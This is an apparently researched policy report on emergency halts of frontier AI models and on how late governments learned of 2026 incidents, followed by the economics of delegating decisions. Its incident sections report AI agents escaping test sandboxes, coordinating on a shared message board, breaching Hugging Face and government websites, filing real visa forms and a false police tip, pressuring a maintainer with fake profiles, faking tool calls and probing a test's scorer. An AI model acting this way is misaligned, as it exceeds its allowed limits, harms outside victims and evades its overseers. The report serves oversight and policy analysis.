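# Information asymmetry between AI developers and governments in emergency halt decisions

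## Who sees the danger and who has the power to act

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows something that the other party needs to know. In decisions about dangerous AI systems, the company that built the system usually knows more, but only a government, if anyone, has the power to compel that company to act. This report covers frontier developers, which are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws use different thresholds of computing power or revenue to define which companies they cover. An emergency halt means stopping a model's training, internal use or public service, wholly or in part, because of suspected imminent danger. A developer can choose to halt its own model, while a government's command to halt one is called a shutdown order.

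Policymakers already know a slower version of this problem, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An emergency leaves only hours or days to make the same choice, and the company has the evidence while the government has the authority. The problem is no longer hypothetical. According to a September explainer on CNA, OpenAI said in July 2026 that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

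### What a halt can stop

A halt can take effect at five levels, which differ mainly in what they leave running.

| Level | What stops | What can go on running |
|---|---|---|
| User account | One customer's access | The same model for everybody else |
| Public service | Access for all outside customers | Copies that staff and the company's own AI agents use |
| Internal use | Work with the model inside the company | Training, and any copies outside the company |
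| Training run | Further changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Versions that the company saved earlier |
| Underlying computers | Everything on the machines concerned | Copies on other machines |

A halt at one level does not have to include the others. A company can end a training run and continue selling the finished model, or close the public service while its engineers keep using the same system.

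Emergency halt laws can miss the dangers legislators have in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and it excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) and other structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

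A halt can also affect people beyond those an order names. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive therefore restricted both public service and internal use, but did not require a complete stop to either. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that access is hard to restrict by nationality in practice because requests reach a model through internal tools, autonomous agents and other software as well as from people who log in.

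A developer often needs other companies' help to halt a model on the computers that run it. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic account of proposals that California published in November 2026, lists steps that developers would have to prepare with cloud providers: ending training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these steps periodically, partly to make sure that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. State officials concede that a model already running on independent outside servers is difficult to disable. A complete halt is therefore realistic only while every copy remains on machines that the developer or its suppliers control.

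### Five moments in an incident

Five moments in an incident matter to a halt. The first is occurrence, when the model does the dangerous thing. Next come recording, when a trace of the act enters the developer's logs, and recognition, when an employee reads the trace and understands that it points to danger. The fourth is notification, when the developer tells a government about it. The last is the halt, when the system stops, at whatever level.

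The order of these moments can vary, and some never occur. A developer may halt first and notify afterwards, and an automatic safeguard may close an account before anyone has recognised the danger. Recording depends on choices that a company made long before the incident. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and it says that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. If a company never kept a record, or has since deleted it, neither its staff nor an investigator can later use it to recognise the danger.

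A developer can also hold evidence without noticing it, such as a complete record in its logs of an incident that no employee knows about. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected before release. Staff can also misjudge the evidence they do examine. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, often miss important capabilities, and that it is hard to translate their results into a level of risk.

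The remedy for a late warning depends on where the delay occurred. Suppose a company's engineers recognised a danger on Monday and the company told the government on Friday. A legal duty to notify directly addresses that failure of disclosure. If nobody read the logs until Friday, the same duty alone would have changed nothing, and only closer monitoring would have helped. For the same reason, it matters when a legal deadline starts to run. CNA notes that US securities rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, counted from when the company determines that the incident is material to investors. That determination may come long after the intrusion.

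### What the developer holds

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on legal disputes, lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them. They include the model (its weights, internal activations and outputs), the data behind it, documents that reveal design decisions, and logs of what the system did after release. According to the paper, those logs are the primary source on how a system behaves in practice, and access to the model or its data, the usual subject of such disputes, does not settle that question. A government deciding whether to order an emergency halt is in much the same position as a litigant but has far less time.

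The paper's list also includes computing power and analytical tools. An agency that received every log within the hour would still need machines to search them, software to reconstruct what an AI agent did, and people who could tell a dangerous act from a strange but harmless one. Most of those people work for the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, accepts that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. It describes the law as an arrangement in which companies manage their own risks and disclose their evidence while public bodies check their claims.

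The asymmetry is greatest for models that a company uses internally and has not released. Outsiders can experiment with a public model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Legal authority only partly solves this problem. A provision may oblige covered developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but an official must know that the law covers a company before sending it a request, and lacks that knowledge when the systems are internal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) divides the missing information into the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of internal models. *The Closing Window* considers the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically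 dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

### What the government holds

Governments have information that developers lack. They gather intelligence on foreign states and criminal groups, which can help indicate whether somebody is trying to steal or misuse a model. *The Closing Window* urges governments to track AI progress in other countries as well, partly to detect when a rival approaches a dangerous threshold. A developer may need this intelligence to decide whether a suspicious pattern of use is a student's experiment or a hostile operation.

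A government can also compare companies. An agency that reads reports from several of them can spot a weakness common to all their models, which no single company could see from its own logs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers to evaluate their models before release: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack allows the state to pass these reports to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security.

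Public agencies are also customers of AI developers. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) describe models used by government agencies and contractors, with access to classified information and secure networks. They propose that agencies monitor these models much as they monitor staff who could leak secrets or sabotage operations. If a model misbehaves on a classified network, the agency may well see it first, and the developer may have no right to look. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds that both sides have weak incentives for public disclosure in such settings, because states hesitate to reveal where they use AI and developers face commercial and contractual pressure to keep failures quiet.

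The June directive is the clearest case so far of a government having information that the developer lacked. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic complained that the government's letter contained no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing what it believed to be the underlying report, the company concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

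Anthropic was not a neutral judge of whether its own product should stay on sale, but the dispute does not depend on who was right about the jailbreak. The government knew of a finding, the developer knew how it compared with the abilities of models already on the market, and the halt came before the two had agreed on what the finding meant. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, partly in return for information. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to inform the government of any malicious activity.

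### Who may order a halt

At the start of December 2026, few authorities have an explicit power to halt a frontier model. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. These measures concern a model's availability on the market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a training run. The United States appears to have no general federal power of this kind. According to CNA, no single federal law is aimed at frontier developers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. The federal government can still use older statutes, as it did in June with what Mondaq's note calls the first known use of export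 controls on a particular frontier model. California has no authority to shut a model down immediately, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CSIS found that the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not contain the shutdown obligation of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

That could change within months. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power needs legislation, and legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). In Washington, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.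 Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had worked on a draft with a power to block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged on 1 December that the shape of any AI legislation was not yet clear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Under California's proposal, the developer would act first, and the state could step in if the company refused or failed to contain its system. To do so, the state would have to know in time that a danger existed and that the company was not dealing with it. Any government that wants to use such a power must settle how it will learn of a danger, whether it will have its own staff or independent evaluators inside the company, and whether the developer must halt before or after notifying it.

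## How long governments waited to learn of the 2026 incidents

Two of the 2026 incidents have complete enough dates to measure how long a government waited for a developer's warning. Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme Medicare, waited 83 days to hear that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. OpenAI's list of key events in the best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, has no entry for telling a government.

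The table sets six incidents against the five moments described earlier. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Occurrence | Recording | Recognition by the developer | Notification of a government | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | At the time, in agent transcripts and server files | Warning signs from 26 May; link to the attack found on 20 July | Unknown | Test runs from 19 July; all work with the main model on 25 July |
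| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission, by 7 September; exact date unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | In stored training and test runs | By 12 August | 10 September | Unknown |
| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | In test transcripts | Late September | White House, 9 October; State Department, unknown | Unknown |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | In test transcripts | 28 September | 7 October | Test process ended after discovery; exact date unknown |
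| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | At least one in June; other dates unknown | In stored test runs | By 30 July; exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published the fullest chronology of the attack in a technical report on 26 August. The company had been measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet. The agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and they all shared.

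Agents had begun to misuse Artifactory two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team observed message board activity and forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents used publicly visible login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

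Two alerts followed, the first on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a scan for open entry points inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought Artifactory down. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication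 meant.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. On 10 July one of them found 14 valid Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them to a new message board. Early the next day the agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose its credentials, and by the afternoon they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. They went from a single server process to administrative access across several of the company's clusters in less than 13 hours. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

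Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

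The halt took longer than the attribution. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the main model's family by 23 July. It stopped all training and inference (running the model to produce outputs) with the model itself on 25 July, then found one more version from the same family still in use and shut that down on 29 July. A government that had ordered a complete stop on 20 July would have waited nine days for it, even with a developer that was trying to comply.

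OpenAI's list of key events covers only technical matters and ends on 20 July, so the company may have told a government even though the list does not mention it. Any government could have read about OpenAI's role on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. California officials discussed the attack at a hearing on 10 August. According to Mission Local, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at the hearing that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

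The notification date is also missing for an earlier OpenAI incident. Agents hijacked a German wiki in May, and the public learned of OpenAI's involvement only in September, from a Reuters report. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadlines that EU law sets for such reports.

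### The Medicare portal and the Australian hearing

Government papers also document what happened after the warning about the Australian incident arrived. On 23 November the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* assembled a timeline. Early on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

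OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, US time, which makes the interval 84 days. It is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where Services Australia staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day. They rated the incident as low in impact. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the break-in. The agency had focused first on repairing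 its website, and it had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute when Gallagher's office asked about it. A notice that reaches one part of a government can therefore take another week to reach the officials who would decide whether the model itself was dangerous.

Australian officials also did not rush to make the breach public. On 18 September, Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer of Services Australia, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the incident later that month.

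OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reported that he conceded it is better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical situation and looked for technical counterparts. He agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

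The hearing also revealed that OpenAI was still searching around 50 petabytes of data for further incidents involving its agents, in a review that went back to tests from November 2025. The search used AI models that cost the company over $500,000 a day. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

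### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the review turned up several cases involving federal, state and local agencies. In one, Mythos 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, had to identify the place shown in a photograph. It found access tokens for a government property map and sent requests directly to the map's server.

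*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. New federal guidance calls this a control incident, meaning that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not they affect anyone outside. The August applications are more troubling because Anthropic had by then been reviewing past transcripts for at least a week and had published its first findings, which evidently did not stop new runs from going wrong.

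The Philadelphia tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, which the company had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder. At 11.27 pm on 18 July the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the department's website treated the message as spam and no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

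Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police department as calling a two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable" and as saying that Anthropic had ended the testing process responsible for the tip. On 9 October the company contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development. The unit said in a statement carried by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and that the activity had stopped. Anthropic maintained that these cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a message in a spam folder, but the recipients' filters and procedures did more to limit the impact than any safeguard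 of Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's breaches of three organisations

An earlier stage of the same effort had found more serious incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Three versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, which Anthropic did not name. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reported that in all three cases Claude was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic found the breaches while checking more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

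It is harder to establish when Anthropic first had reason to suspect something. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside security firm, had seen anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, complaining that Anthropic's first response had not addressed the question. The office also asked whether anybody collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. The date suggests that Anthropic places its own discovery around 23 July, a week before it went public, but the letter does not establish this.

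According to the first letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, revealed a related case on 4 August, in which agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

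### How much of the delay came before recognition

In most of these incidents, the developer took longer to recognise the event than to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to report it. The visa applications filed in May went unnoticed for at least sixteen weeks, and the White House heard of them within about three weeks of their discovery. Better monitoring could have produced these warnings months earlier, while a strict reporting deadline would have saved only days.

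The Medicare breach fits this pattern less well. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise it and then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The documents show only that the company had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have recognised the breach sooner and waited longer to report it. During those four weeks, the company knew what had happened, the affected agency did not, and the vulnerability remained open on a public website. Kwon's explanation that OpenAI wanted more facts first is plausible, but Services Australia needed only five days to confirm the flaw after receiving the email.

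It is harder to say when OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face attack, because it did so in stages. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after it began. But staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission by late May, and on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders understood that agents were using a message board and moving across the network. They judged this not serious enough to stop a test, and closer monitoring alone would not have corrected that judgement. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

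OpenAI has since put more weight on automatic detection. It estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though staff would still have had to act on the alert. The only evidence from practice is Kwon's statement to the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that this had allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Public criticism in Australia over its earlier delay gave OpenAI a strong reason to report quickly, so this one case is little evidence of how it would behave without that criticism.

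Two features of the evidence probably make the delays look shorter than they are. The companies themselves reported when they recognized each incident, and they look better if they found it late than if they found it early and kept quiet. The sample also includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Both companies searched their old records because of the attack at Hugging Face, and without it the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip might never have been found.

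### When the victim speaks first

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. At the time, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken out of their limits but not where they had gone, while Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, scorned OpenAI's announcement, which presented the two companies as partners. In her account, quoted by The National (2026), Hugging Face caught an intruder and found out that it was OpenAI. OpenAI says that its responders approached Hugging Face with the stolen credentials, and that the two investigations then matched. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server in its records, but OpenAI's chronology does not show which company made the connection first.

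A government could not have based a shutdown order on Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, because an order needs a recipient and a model to stop, and the only public facts at that point concerned the damage. According to The Record, Hugging Face, the victim, tried to use leading AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work.

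Most victims in 2026 did not notice the incidents. Services Australia did not know that an agent had been in its portal, and the Philadelphia police had a false tip in their spam folder with nothing to show that it came from an AI model. Hugging Face, by contrast, is a technology company with its own security team, and it faced hundreds of agents over several days. A government that relies on victims to report attacks will hear about large, conspicuous ones on capable organisations and miss most of the others.

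### What METR and Redwood agreed not to examine

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the Hugging Face attack: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read or had AI agents analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke with nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

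Their agreement of 29 July limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. None concerned the staff who were supposed to be watching the agents. Wijk and colleagues say they agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the effectiveness of the company's investigation and planned remedies. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that a thorough investigation should ask, among other things, which safeguards were active when an incident occurred.

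OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The period excludes the May message boards, which an internal team saw, and the 19 July alert that led to the discovery. It includes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but the investigators had no mandate to ask why OpenAI let the run continue after the first alert or who decided to restart the tests two days after the second.

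Even for the questions they could ask, the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the model that drove the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Agents had also faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. Some agents had gained administrator rights by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone altered the board but cannot rule it out.

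They did not see OpenAI's report before it appeared, and they had no mandate to check its claims. Their work supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's word for what employees saw in May and June, whom they told, and when senior staff understood it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it is still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". To answer that question, an investigator would need the internal team's messages from late May, the on-call notes of 27 June and the record of the decision to resume testing on 7 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack and could seek these records.

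## When the better-informed party should decide: the economics of delegation

A government that learns of danger late can keep the decision to halt and rely on the developer's report, or it can leave the decision to the developer. Economists have studied this kind of choice for more than forty years, mostly as it arises in companies, where a head office must decide how far to trust a manager who knows more than it does and wants something slightly different. Most of the theory comes from three papers, published in 1982, 1997 and 2002. All three deal with a decision-maker who depends on somebody else's information, though none concerns AI.

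### Why a developer's interests differ from the public's

A frontier developer does not want its model to cause a disaster, which would drive away customers, bring lawsuits and perhaps destroy the company. But when it halts a model, it bears most of the immediate losses itself, in sales, idle computers and delayed research. If it carries on and the model does harm, much of the damage falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. Courts can make the company pay for some of this, but victims must first discover the harm and prove who caused it, and the company cannot pay more than it owns. Even a developer that weighs its own gains and losses honestly will therefore tolerate more danger than the public would.

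Competition widens the difference between the developer's loss from a halt and society's. Customers who leave during a halt may move to a rival and stay there. The developer loses that revenue, but society loses much less because the rival is still serving those customers.

Employees also have their own interests, and a team with a deadline may have a stronger reason than the company as a whole to continue a training run. Nothing published so far shows whether such pressure affected the OpenAI staff who let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and an honest misjudgement would have looked the same from outside.

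### Why an interested party reports vaguely

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed party will reveal to a decision-maker whose aims differ from its own. In the simplest version of their model, applied to AI, a danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows the value. The government chooses how strictly to respond, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the response to equal the danger. The developer wants a response milder by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

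The government cannot rely on exact figures from the developer in this setting. Suppose b is 0.1. If the government believed every figure it received, a developer that saw a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5. The government would learn to add 0.1 to each report, the developer would then lower its figures further, and the figures would become meaningless. Crawford and Sobel proved that the informed party ends up revealing only which of a few intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

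In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each interval is 4b wider than the one above it. When b is 0.1, only two intervals fit. The developer can report "high" for dangers above 0.7 and "low" for everything else, and the government responds with the average of the interval, 0.85 or 0.35. A developer that sees a danger of exactly 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching its report. Once b reaches 0.25, a second interval no longer fits, and the government learns nothing from the report.

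The wide interval is always on the side that the informed party favours. A government can therefore believe a developer that wants mild treatment when it raises an alarm, and can infer the level of danger fairly precisely, because the alarm runs against the developer's interest. The developer's reassurances are much less informative. In the example, "low" covers every level of danger from 0 to 0.7.

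This result depends on the report being cheap talk, meaning that a false statement carries no penalty and the government cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which the informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie. A legally required incident report falls between the two, since the government can check some of its contents and punish any false statements it discovers. Crawford and Sobel's result is best read as a warning about reporting without those checks. A second informed source can also help. Wolitzky shows that two informed parties may both tell the truth if the decision-maker responds to any disagreement with an action they both dislike, though he concedes that this assumption is not necessarily realistic.

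People in laboratory experiments are more honest than the theory predicts, but only up to a point. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, had participants play managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations had arisen. Both players wanted the same project in three of the situations and opposite ones in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. A government can therefore infer little from a long run of honest routine reports about how a developer will report when the truth could lead to the loss of its main product.

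### The right to decide and the ability to use it

A government can have the legal power to halt a model and still have little influence over whether the model stops. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A better-informed subordinate can have real authority without formal authority, because a superior who knows too little to choose for herself will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes if their aims are not too far apart.

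Their model makes it possible to calculate what the formal right is worth. Let E be the probability that the superior learns enough to choose well and e the probability that the subordinate does. Her preferred option is worth B to her, and the subordinate's preferred option is worth on average a fraction α of that. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected benefit is:

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide
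- eαB + (1 − e)EB if she gives it to the subordinate

For given values of E and e, the difference between the two is Ee(1 − α)B. The formal right therefore matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. Suppose a developer understands a danger 90% of the time, a government understands it 5% of the time, and α is 0.6. The right to decide is then worth 1.8% of B to the government. If the government understood the danger half the time, the right would be worth ten times as much. A shutdown power is therefore worth very little if the legislature that creates it doesn't also give officials a way to learn about dangers.

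How likely each party is to be informed also depends on who has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into gathering information, because what he learns is less likely to affect the decision. Similarly, a developer that needed permission to act on a warning might invest less in looking for warnings. The effect may be weaker for AI developers than for division managers, because developers also have commercial reasons to monitor their models.

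Formal authority can also discourage candour. If a subordinate's aims differ widely from his superior's, he withholds information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. If their aims are close, he may share more under a superior's authority than he would on his own. A shutdown power could therefore make developers less forthcoming when a government most needs their information, so penalties for withholding it and protections for reporting it are important.

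Urgency weakens the superior's position further. Aghion and Tirole argue that the less time a superior has to decide, the less thoroughly she investigates and the more likely she is to approve the proposal in front of her. They add, without modeling it formally, that a subordinate might therefore delay a self-serving proposal, and that a superior might then be suspicious of late proposals. A government that receives a developer's reassurance at the last moment has grounds for the same suspicion.

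The paper also describes contingent delegation, an arrangement between full control and full delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, but the superior can review the decision afterwards and reverse it at a high cost. She will do so only when the stakes justify the cost. California's November proposal, which makes the state a backstop to the developer, is much the same.

### When handing over the decision beats asking for a report

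Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two options using Crawford and Sobel's model. If the government lets the developer choose the response, every response is too mild by b, and the government's expected loss is b². If the government asks for a report and chooses for itself, it corrects for the bias but loses some of the detail the developer has. With a two-interval report, its expected loss is b² + 1/48. If it learns nothing, its expected loss is 1/12.

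When the conflict of interest, b, is 0.1, the government's loss is 0.010 if it delegates the decision, 0.031 if it asks for a report and 0.083 if it decides blind. Delegation does best because a small conflict makes the report much less informative but shifts the informed party's own decision only slightly. The advantage disappears when the conflict is large compared with the government's uncertainty. In this example, delegation is worse than deciding blind once b² exceeds 1/12, or b exceeds about 0.29.

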